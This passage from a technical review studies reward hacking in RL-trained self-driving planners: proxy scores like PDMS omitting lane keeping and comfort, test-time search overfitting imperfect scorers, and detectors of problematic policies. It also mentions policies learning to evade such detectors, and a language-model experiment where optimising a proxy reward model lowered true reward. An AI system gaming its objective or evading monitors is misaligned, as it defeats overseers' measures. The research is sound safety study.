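An optimiser that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, both rewards rise. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to slide along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as optimisation continues.

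Karwowski and colleagues use this to work out when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the optimiser's path and the proxy's direction, and suppose the true reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's. The path is then at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction, so the true reward must still be rising if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. This is the same as requiring cos φ > sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its steepest possible gain times cos φ, so the optimiser should stop when

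(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < (steepest possible gain) × sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, for example, it should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

This rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is so cautious because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle θ, even though most of the other true rewards within that angle would have kept rising.

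Driving engineers would struggle to use the rule, because they don't know θ, and the guarantee fails if their estimate is too low. A planner trained by imitation also tends to act almost the same way each time it meets a given situation, so in the geometric picture it probably starts close to a face, with little of the safe first stretch left.

### Searching harder with the same network

TOAD, the run-time search from the previous section, allows a cleaner test in driving. The planner's weights stay fixed, so researchers can vary the search alone. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it works. TOAD converts the planner's chosen plan into accelerations and turning rates, draws 64 variations, and uses a second network, the scorer, to predict how well each would do. It keeps the best eight, draws 64 new variations from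 a distribution fitted to them, and repeats. The search maximises

predicted score − 0.5 × (distance from original plan)² − 0.05 × (comfort violations)

where TOAD measures the distance in accelerations and turning rates. The distance term is an anchor. It discourages the search from wandering off to plans that the scorer rates highly but can't judge reliably.

For a planner called iPad, EPDMS peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the imperfect match between the scorer and EPDMS, and note that the scorer doesn't model extended comfort. Zhu and colleagues studied a search that optimised PDMS instead. The plan with the highest predicted score improved on actual PDMS but got worse on EPDMS and on driving direction, which PDMS doesn't include.

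When Zhu and colleagues ran TOAD with an objective that did include driving direction, the final plans complied with it slightly more often than the original plans. This is some of the best evidence that the missing term matters, because the search method was the same. However, the test scenes also differed, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

The penalties helped too. Removing the anchor lowered EPDMS by 4.5 points for the planner DrivoR and 4.1 for iPad, and removing the comfort penalty lowered iPad's by 1.6. Zhu and colleagues found that, late in the PDMS search, TOAD's final choice, which accounts for the penalties, did better on driving direction than the plan with the highest predicted score. An anchor can therefore partly protect a quality that no term measures.

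However, Xu and colleagues' evidence on search length and penalties comes from a small validation set. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveTTO*, describe it as eight pairs of original scenes and their continuations. When they reproduced TOAD, it lowered DrivoR's EPDMS by 5.1 points on these pairs but raised it by 1.1 on the full test. The peak at exactly five rounds may not hold on other data.

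The full test of difficult scenes gives a better picture of lane keeping. In the results that Xu and colleagues report, all scores are out of 100:

| Planner | Search rounds | EPDMS, before → after search | Lane keeping, original scenes | Lane keeping, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 5 | 34.7 → 49.8 | 94.2 → 93.6 | 46.8 → 54.8 |
| RAP-DINO | 5 | 39.6 → 49.0 | 94.7 → 92.9 | 52.3 → 52.1 |
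| DrivoR | 5 | 54.6 → 56.3 | 94.9 → 94.0 | 56.1 → 57.1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 100 | 40.9 → 49.7 | 95.8 → 89.1 | 50.7 → 55.7 |
| GTRS-A | 100 | 45.4 → 51.7 | 94.9 → 89.1 | 53.7 → 57.8 |
| ZTRS | 100 | 48.1 → 49.2 | 96.2 → 90.7 | 60.4 → 58.8 |

EPDMS rose for all six planners, while their lane keeping in the original scenes fell. The three planners with 100 rounds of search lost 5.5 to 6.7 points of lane keeping, and the three with five rounds lost 0.6 to 1.8. The longer search may explain the larger losses, but the planners with 100 rounds also choose from vocabularies of more than 8,000 trajectories, so their searches may have started from a wider spread of plans. In the reproduction by Rao and colleagues, each search started from 64 of the planner's proposals. Lane keeping again fell for all six, by 0.9 to 3.7 points, but RAP-DINO lost the most.

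In the synthetic scenes, lane keeping improved for four of the six. Comfort also improved when Xu and colleagues tested DrivoR in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, where its scores on four datasets rose from between 89.8 and 94.1 to between 97.9 and 99.1. TOAD varies accelerations and turning rates rather than points on the road, which keeps its plans smooth, and it penalises discomfort directly. A stronger optimiser can improve the ride if its design accounts for comfort.

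Driving results so far show no clear link between network size and the gap. The larger ReCogDrive model's lane keeping fell less than the smaller one's, but its extended comfort fell more. With only one pair of models, each tested only before and after RL, the results can't show how these declines developed during training.

### When the scorer is wrong

A longer search can also fail because the scorer makes mistakes. When Xu and colleagues searched with a scorer trained to judge only a fixed set of trajectories, DrivoR's EPDMS fell from 54.6 to 24.7. Rao and colleagues added 960 candidate plans to the 64 that each of six planners already had. The PDMS of the best available plan rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but that of the plan a single scorer selected fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

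Unlike a silent loss, this kind of failure shows up on the official benchmark, because the real score falls. The two problems also need different remedies. Using two scorers instead of one raised the PDMS of the selected plans by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but two scorers that both learned to predict PDMS would still not account for driving direction.

An average gain can also hide serious losses in individual scenes. Rao and colleagues' search method, DriveTTO, raised mean PDMS from 94.88 to 95.51 over 12,146 scenes. It improved about 102 of the 198 scenes where the planner had scored zero, but it reduced 41 others to zero and lowered the score by more than 20 points in 118 scenes. A simpler search raised the mean by only 0.22 points but had losses that large in just 11 scenes.

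### Catching a sudden change

More optimisation doesn't always make the drive worse, so a team has to watch for the point where it does. If the change is gradual, such as jerk rising a little with each new version of a planner, engineers can see the trend and stop. In the merge task there was little warning, because stopping on the ramp is a different behaviour from merging badly. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition and argue that extrapolating from weaker policies isn't enough to predict it.

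They therefore tested whether software could detect a bad policy without access to the true reward. Their detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best. The unknown policy drives, and at regular intervals the detector measures how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. It uses one of two standard distances between probability distributions, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger, and takes either the mean or the range of those distances over the run.

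The results below are the percentage of times a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
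| Merge, mean speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60 on at least one task. The two detectors that use the mean did little better than guessing on the case where cars stop on the ramp. A team that didn't already know the fault couldn't tell which detector to trust.

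The better results are also uncertain because the tests were small. The test in the first row had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so its score of 81.0 means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the test excluded ambiguous ones, which probably made it easier. Labelling by comparison may also explain why most policies count as problematic in both traffic tasks with wrong weights, although the main results report harm from only one of the two weights.

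These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. NoRD's driving changed a lot during RL, mostly for the better, and such a detector might have flagged it. Pan and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use a detector during training to penalise suspicious behaviour. The detector's output would then become part of the proxy, and the policy could learn to evade it.

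## Does learning from human drivers supply the missing objectives?

ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and DiffusionDrive kept their lanes better before RL training than after it. They had learned lane keeping from recordings of human drivers, and PDMS has no term for it. Human drivers mostly brake gently, hold a steady position and leave room for cyclists, so a policy that imitates them picks up these habits without anyone listing them.

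Listing the objectives by hand is hard. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that GIGAFLOW, a policy trained in simulation without human data, needed nine individually tuned reward terms to drive naturally. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely might drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

This is a good reason to start from human driving. But the loss that measures how well a policy imitates people is also a proxy objective, with its own gaps.

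### What a displacement loss leaves out

A simple imitation loss for a planner is the average distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones:

loss = (1/T) Σ |planned position − human position|

Suppose a car 2 m wide is in a 3.5 m lane, and the human driver is half a metre left of centre, which leaves 25 cm between the car and the left lane line. A plan 30 cm to the left of the human's path crosses the line, while a plan 30 cm to the right is almost centred, but both have a loss of 0.3 m.

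The loss can miss discomfort in the same way. A plan that stays 10 cm to the left of the human's path has a loss of 0.1 m and gives the same ride as the human did. If the points of the plan alternate between 10 cm left and 10 cm right every half second, the loss is still 0.1 m, but the path implies sideways accelerations of about 1.6 m/s² in alternating directions. Engineers can add terms for heading or smoothness, as the Qwen-Drive team did, but that means listing objectives by hand again.

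Each recording also shows only one way of handling the scene. If the driver waited behind a parked van, a displacement loss penalises a plan that passes the van safely. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) aims to address this limitation.

Human drivers also speed, cut corners and drift. If the recorded driver was speeding, the loss penalizes the policy for keeping to the limit. The recordings are imperfect too. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, inferred drivers' steering and acceleration from recorded positions. When they replayed these actions in a simulator, cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time, probably more because of reconstruction errors than bad driving. They trained only on the autonomous vehicle that had collected the data, because its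 positions were the most accurate, so software may have done some of the driving they treated as human.

### Small errors add up

Waymo, the self-driving company, found the limits of imitation early. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a planner on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. The planner received a top-down picture of the road, the traffic and the route. In simulation, the version trained only by imitation handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane following well.

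When the policy started off-centre near a bend, it recovered in none of 20 variations. Good drivers rarely end up in that position, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from it. A policy that drives itself will reach it through small errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore created artificial mistakes. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Training on these examples let the planner recover in half of the 20 variations.

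They also added losses for overlapping with another road user, leaving the road and straying from the route's shape. In the final version, training ignored the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, which made the added losses count for more. This version recovered every time. In another set of tests, it hit a parked car 10 per cent of the time, while the other versions did so about half the time. But it was too aggressive behind a slow car, and grazed the edge of the road in two cases while trying to pass.

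The pure-imitation version drove much worse than the final version, but its plans were closer to the human paths on 10,000 recorded examples. A team that chose between them by displacement from those paths would have picked the worse driver.

### Copying the wrong cause

A policy can also predict what drivers do without learning why they do it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives the car, it never brakes for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes.

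They tested the idea in several simple control tasks and games. In Pong, for example, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a number. The policy that saw this number predicted the expert's moves in recordings held back from training better than the policy that didn't, but it played worse.

They also found the pattern in earlier results from a driving simulator based on the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that saw the car's past positions fitted held-out recordings better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

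Past motion is a common false cause, because what a driver did a moment ago usually predicts what they do next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Bansal and colleagues warned that a trained planner might stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down. They hid past motion in half of their training examples so that the network had to use the road scene.

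Copying past motion may look comfortable. The baseline that only held its speed and direction beat PDM-Closed on extended comfort, but such a planner can be smooth and consistent and still fail to brake when it should.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or let the network act on different subsets and compare the rewards. The second method doesn't need an expert, but it needs a reward, so someone has to define good driving.

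### Adding a reward to imitation

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, another Waymo team (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined the two methods, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward had only two terms, which penalised coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. They left everything else to an imitation term.

The table shows the versions trained on the hardest tenth of the data. A ten-second run counts as a failure if the car collides with something or leaves the road. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive during training and rewards it for resembling the recordings.

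| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress relative to the human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| RL alone | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The policy trained by RL alone steered and accelerated to extremes far more often than people do. Lu and colleagues describe this behavior as swerving and abrupt acceleration. Adding the imitation term brought the policy's actions close to the human pattern, which is good evidence that imitation can restore a quality the reward omits.

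The reward also omitted progress along the route, and imitation only partly made up for this. The combined policy covered about 10 percentage points less of the route than the policy trained by imitation alone. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the loss without greatly reducing safety.

Lane keeping may also have got worse. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by type, and the counts add up to 40 for each of two policies. Seven of the combined policy's failures were collisions after it had moved into another lane, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. The sample is small, and it shows each type's share of the failures rather than how often it occurred. But the combined policy failed only about 40 per cent less often in the hardest scenes, and that difference is too small to explain a rise from none to seven.

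### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Newer methods train the policy on errors it makes itself rather than on artificial ones. In *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026), a network predicts the car's path for the next six seconds, the car moves along the first part of that path, and the network predicts again from the car's new position. The loss compares each new prediction with the original human path, so the network learns to steer back toward that path.

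They also stop the training signal from passing backwards through the car's movement. They argue that otherwise the network could adjust an earlier prediction to make the next one easier, instead of learning to recover. Networks trained without this block had the fewest collisions at the replanning interval used in training and did worse at other intervals, which fits the explanation.

On the nuScenes dataset, ordinary and closed-loop training gave almost the same results when the car followed a single six-second prediction. When the car made a new prediction every half second, closed-loop training cut the off-road rate from 5.65 to 1.86 per cent and collisions from 3.95 to 3.08 per cent. That off-road rate was still about twice the closed-loop rate with a single prediction. The benefit was smaller on the Argoverse 2 dataset, where the off-road rate fell from 16.7 to 15.1 per cent.

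Yadav and colleagues counted how often the car broke comfort limits, because steering back to the human path could have made the ride rougher. With corrections, violations for forward and backward jerk fell from 0.44 to 0.10 per cent, while acceleration violations were similar (0.13 and 0.15 per cent). The jerk figures varied a lot between training runs, but they show no sign that corrections made the ride worse.

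Sideways comfort violations were negligible for both versions, even though one left the road in more than 5 per cent of cases. Yadav and colleagues explain that comfort limits depend on how sharply a car corrects its path, not how far it has strayed. A car can therefore drift slowly out of its lane without breaking any comfort limit.

Such drift can also pass the lane-keeping rule in EPDMS. With the same lane and car widths as before, a car that starts on the centreline and drifts sideways at a steady 0.25 m/s crosses the lane line after three seconds. By the end of a four-second NAVSIM plan it is a metre off-centre, but it just passes because it has been beyond the half-metre limit for only two seconds.

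### Paying a policy to stay close to human driving

Many current methods combine a reward with a penalty for departing from human behaviour:

maximise E[R] − β · D(policy, human)

E[R] is the expected reward, D measures how far the policy's behaviour is from a model of human driving, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. At β = 0 this is ordinary RL. With a very large β it is close to imitation, and the policy also copies the human drivers' faults and any errors in the model of them. Values in between balance gains on the stated goals against staying close to human behaviour that the reward doesn't cover. The part of ReCogDrive's training that encourages imitation works this way, and NoRD's human-derived vocabulary is a stricter version of the same idea.

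Without such a penalty, *SPACeR* (2025) warns, rewards for reaching a goal and avoiding collisions can lead to unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky rewarded simulated drivers only for reaching their goals and penalized them for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. In the training scenes, the average distance from the recorded human paths fell from 1.32 to 0.54 with a small penalty. The share of cars reaching their goals fell by about one percentage point, and the off-road rate rose by less than one. The policy also avoided many of the flaws in its model of human driving. It left the road in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, compared with over 12 per cent for cars replaying the recorded actions.

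The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues simulates far more driving, about 60 years' worth, and varies the amount of human data. Their reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how the policies drove among recorded human traffic, as percentages with the published margins.

| Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
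|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 1.4 ± 0.4 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the 1.6 per cent rate of a policy trained by imitation on 52 days of driving. But the off-road rate roughly doubled, even though the reward directly penalises leaving the road, possibly because a model trained on so little driving gives poor guidance in places its drivers never went. These rates also don't measure comfort or lane position, so they can't show how well the penalty preserved either one.

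### How to measure the distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for the penalty. It uses the same definition of reward hacking as before, with a base policy, such as a model of human driving, as the reference. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in the situations the base policy encounters.

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much the true reward changes:

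true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. For example, if r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has improved. If r is 0.5, the proxy must gain more than 0.87 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

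The test used the merge task, where mean speed was the proxy and policies learned to block the ramp. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a penalty for unusual behaviour should prevent the blocking. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, in thousands, so values closer to zero are better.

| Training in the merge task | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy (model of human driving) | −2.28 |
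| Proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

Adding any of the three penalties produced a policy that improved on human driving, whereas the policy trained without one did disastrously. The choice of penalty mattered less here than in controlling a patient's glucose, where policies trained with penalties on actions failed to beat the base policy and those trained with penalties on situations and actions did much better.

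Small changes in action can lead to very different situations. A policy that steers slightly too far left at every moment takes almost the same actions as a human, but it ends up out of its lane. A penalty on actions alone could therefore miss the slow drift that Yadav and colleagues describe. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation. They can't calculate the size of these changes directly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate it from that network's output.

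The formula for D matters too. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it depends on which policy comes first. Cornelisse and colleagues put the human model first, while *SPACeR* puts the learned policy first. Suppose a policy swerves violently in 10 per cent of cases where humans almost never do. For a choice between swerving and not swerving, the penalties are:

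| How often humans swerve | KL, human first | KL, policy first | χ², policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 10,000 |

When the human model comes first in the divergence, the penalty hardly changes as swerving becomes rarer among humans, because this order mainly penalises a policy for not doing what people often do. When the policy comes first, the KL penalty grows slowly as human swerving becomes rarer, and the χ² penalty grows very quickly. A team that wants to rule out behaviour no human shows therefore has a reason to prefer χ² with the policy first.

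The theorem's guarantee covers only the total true reward, not comfort by itself. Calculating the right β requires r, which depends on the unknown true reward. The merge task results use the best β for each kind of penalty, which a driving team couldn't identify without measuring what people want.

### Learning the reward itself

A team can try to learn what drivers value instead of imitating their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the recorded driving. Closed-loop imitation, as Lu and colleagues used it, is closely related because it learns a signal for how human a drive looks. That signal is also incomplete. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of this method's failures, and 16 were clips, small collisions with something beside the moving car. They suggest that without an explicit collision penalty, the method isn't sensitive to slight contact during otherwise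 realistic driving.

A learned reward can also miss an objective that its labels leave out. For DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao and colleagues had only one human path per scene, so they bend that path into many alternatives and score them in simulation. They then train a network to predict six of the scores, including driving direction. But the planner picks the path with the highest predicted PDMS, which excludes driving direction, so the network's prediction of wrong-way driving doesn't affect the final choice. Rao and colleagues reduce the risk by accepting an alternative as a path to imitate only if it gets full marks for direction and comfort and passes further smoothness checks.

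Passengers could supply preferences directly by saying which of two rides they liked better. A standard model then fits a reward r to their answers:

probability of preferring ride A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reward learned from passengers' comparisons of rides could capture discomfort that no one knows how to write down. But passengers can compare only the rides they have taken, and a reward fitted to those rides may be wrong about others. Laidlaw and colleagues show this problem in language models, which developers often train on rewards learned from human preferences. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. Optimising the proxy alone lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. When they added a χ² penalty for departing from the base policy, the true reward rose to 16.9 instead. A ride-comfort reward learned from passengers would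 probably need a similar penalty, at least until passengers had compared the new kinds of ride that training produced.

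## Should discomfort be priced, ranked or forbidden?

Engineers who find that a driving score leaves out comfort have to decide how to account for it. They can subtract points for each rough moment, use comfort only to choose between equally safe plans, or remove rough manoeuvres from the actions the policy can choose.

Many driving reward functions do not penalize, rank or forbid discomfort. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists nine publications whose driving rewards leave out comfort.

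### Charging for rough driving

The usual remedy is a penalty with a weight:

objective = E[R] − w × E[D]

E[R] is the expected reward for everything else, D measures discomfort, and w is its price. GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained without human data, works this way. Its reward penalises harsh acceleration and jerk, according to Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*. They object that such a penalty makes violations rarer but never rules them out. A rough manoeuvre raises the objective whenever

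extra reward > w × extra discomfort

More training won't remove these manoeuvres, because the best possible policy for this objective includes them.

Suppose a policy loses 1 point for a collision and 0.05 for each burst of harsh braking, and earns 0.01 for each metre of progress. It gains by braking harshly for a pedestrian if this cuts the chance of a collision by more than five percentage points, which is roughly what passengers want. But it also gains by rushing up to a queue and braking late if this earns more than five metres of progress. Raising the braking penalty to 0.5 stops nearly all of the rushing, but the policy then brakes harshly for the pedestrian only if this cuts the chance of a collision by more than 50 percentage points.

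These numbers are made up, but any fixed penalty for discomfort is the same for an emergency as for an impatient driver. A team could vary the penalty with the situation, but Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward function that adapted to the driving context.

Adding up penalties can also produce absurd results. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road and the car loses points for every moment it waits. After a long enough wait, the lost points exceed the penalty for a collision, so driving into the obstacle scores higher than waiting.

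### Planners trained on the extended score

EPDMS counts lane keeping and two kinds of comfort in its score. Most planners in the earlier comparisons were trained on PDMS, so those comparisons left open whether these qualities would recover if training counted them. FlowR2A partly tests this.

Li and colleagues simulated 8,192 candidate trajectories in each training scene and scored them on every EPDMS term except extended comfort. FlowR2A learned to generate trajectories that match a requested set of scores. When it drives, it generates 60 trajectories aimed at high scores, and a second network picks one.

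The table compares it with three other planners on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. The figures for DiffusionDrive come from *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), and the rest come from Li and colleagues.

| Planner | What it learned from | Lane keeping | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | Human driving | 92.7 | 98.3 | 87.2 | 76.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Human driving | 96.8 | 98.3 | 87.7 | 84.5 |
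| Hydra-MDP++ | Human driving and simulated scores, including lane keeping | 94.4 | 98.2 | 70.9 | 81.4 |
| FlowR2A | EPDMS terms except extended comfort | 95.0 | 98.3 | 65.2 | 88.9 |

FlowR2A uses Transfuser's perception network, so Transfuser is the closest comparison. FlowR2A scores 2.3 points higher on lane keeping, which suggests that training on lane-keeping scores helped. But DiffusionDrive keeps its lane better than either planner that trained on those scores. The planners also differ in many other ways, so the evidence that lane keeping recovered is weak. History comfort was already close to its maximum and didn't change.

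Extended comfort, the one term missing from FlowR2A's training, is 22 points lower. Li and colleagues explain that their second network evaluates each moment separately, so it can't detect whether a plan is consistent with the previous one. To add the term, the team would therefore have to train on pairs of consecutive plans as well as add a new weight.

Failing the extended comfort check also lowers the score only a little. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates 64 trajectories and picks the one with the highest predicted PDMS. It passed the extended comfort check only 35.0 per cent of the time but still scored 89.3 EPDMS. With an added penalty for straying from the path of a steadier planner trained by imitation, it passed 75.5 per cent of the time and its EPDMS rose to 90.4.

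Extended comfort has a weight of 2 in 16, so its rise of 40.5 points should by itself add about five points to EPDMS. The total rose by only 1.1, so the steadier choices must have lowered the score by nearly four points through other terms. A team that cared only about the benchmark would have little reason to make this change, although it more than doubles how often consecutive plans agree.

A policy trained on a score can still be consistent. Ang and colleagues list an extended comfort of 91.0 for DiffusionDriveV2, which was trained with RL. But its history comfort fell sharply in tests by Zhu and colleagues, so doing well on one comfort term doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

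### Putting the rules in order

Ranking the rules avoids having to weight discomfort against other objectives. In a lexicographic ordering, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties.

Suppose the first rule is to leave a cyclist as much room as possible and the second is to keep jerk low. Plan A passes the cyclist at 1.50 m with a peak jerk of 1 m/s³. Plan B passes at 1.51 m with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³. Under this ranking, plan B is chosen because jerk counts only when both plans leave equal room, so no improvement in plan A's comfort could make up for the one-centimetre difference.

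The main weakness of ranking for comfort is that distances, times and speeds almost never tie exactly, so a rule ranked below one of them has almost no effect. In the lane change from earlier, ranking speed above smoothness would shorten the manoeuvre to 1.8 seconds, where the tyres reach their limit, just as leaving smoothness out would. Ranking smoothness first is no better, because the car would then never change lanes.

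A threshold can create ties. If the first rule requires only 1.5 m of room, both plans satisfy it and the planner picks plan A, which is gentler. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system by Li and Czarnecki that gives each of its four goals a threshold and ranks comfort last. The thresholds need tuning by hand. Like PDMS, they also create flat regions where different plans get the same score, so a plan that leaves the cyclist 3 m ranks no higher on safety than one that leaves 1.5 m.

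Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced, are more flexible than a strict lexicographic ordering because they let two rules share a rank. Abouelazm and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules with an order of priority, which engineers can draw as a directed graph. The planner looks for the plan that breaks the rules least, considering the most important rules first. Engineers can learn some or all of the priorities from data.

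A rulebook might rank "do not hit anyone" above "do not cross a solid line". When a child runs out, the car may cross the line. On an empty road, every sensible plan satisfies the first rule, so the choice depends on the second and the car stays in its lane. Ranking works here because the higher rule is usually easy to satisfy. It still relies on a threshold, which is now part of each rule's wording. Several plans can tie on "keep 1.5 m from cyclists", which lets lower rules affect the choice, but "keep as far from cyclists as possible" doesn't produce those ties.

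### A gate is only roughly a ranking

The gates in PDMS and EPDMS resemble a ranking because a plan that fails any gate outright scores zero, which puts it below every plan with a positive score.

PDMS differs from a true ranking in several ways. It gives half marks for hitting a static object, so a plan that hits a traffic cone but does everything else perfectly scores 0.5. That is higher than the 0.417 for a plan that hits nothing, makes 60 per cent of the attainable progress and fails the time-to-collision check. A true ranking would also prefer a gentle plan to a rough one when both leave the road, but the gate gives both zero.

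The gate also becomes a penalty that higher scores elsewhere can offset when training maximises the average score. Suppose a policy fails the gates, and so scores zero, in 1 per cent of scenes and averages 0.90 in the rest, for a mean of 0.891. If it drives more boldly, fails in 5 per cent of scenes and averages 0.95 in the rest, its mean rises to 0.903. Training would therefore favour the bolder driving, even though it fails five times as often.

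Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of training on EPDMS in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using the score itself as the reward. They took an imitation-trained planner built on a vision-language model and trained it further with GRPO, an RL method that computes advantages the same way ReCogDrive does. On NAVSIM's difficult scenes, the planner made much more progress but had more at-fault collisions, and its EPDMS fell. Training with PPO, another RL method, also lowered the score.

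Accepting more risk for more progress can't fully explain this, because the score also got worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute the decline to the gates. If every plan in a group fails a gate and scores zero, the algorithm learns nothing about which came closest to passing. History comfort barely changed in the original scenes and fell slightly in the synthetic ones. The results don't include lane keeping or extended comfort, so they don't show whether a planner rewarded with EPDMS would recover either.

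### Setting a limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning lets engineers state a limit instead of a price:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the highest cost allowed. The cost could be the share of drives that include harsh braking, with d set to 1 per cent. The standard way to solve this problem combines the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

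L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise L, and it adjusts the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to lower L. λ goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down when the policy is safely below it.

The multiplier is still a weight on discomfort, but the algorithm finds it during training, so engineers only have to choose the limit d. A limit such as "harsh braking on at most one drive in a hundred" is much easier to discuss with passengers than a weight of 0.05.

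The limit applies to the average, so this method restricts discomfort without forbidding it. Girgis and colleagues show this in a small grid world, where an agent must avoid lava and keep its battery charged. They allowed violations at a rate of 1 per cent. As the multipliers adapted, the violation rates rose towards that limit, because using the spare allowance made the agent's goals easier to reach. A driving policy could likewise do all its permitted harsh braking at one awkward junction, or use the allowance to save time rather than to avoid crashes.

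With the group-based advantage formula, changing one penalty's multiplier can also change the influence of every other term. This happens if the algorithm adds up the reward and penalties before dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the multiplier affects the divisor. In one of the NAVSIM runs, the penalty for leaving the road had almost the highest possible weight, yet the planner didn't reach its target and its progress kept rising. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the reward and each penalty separately before combining them.

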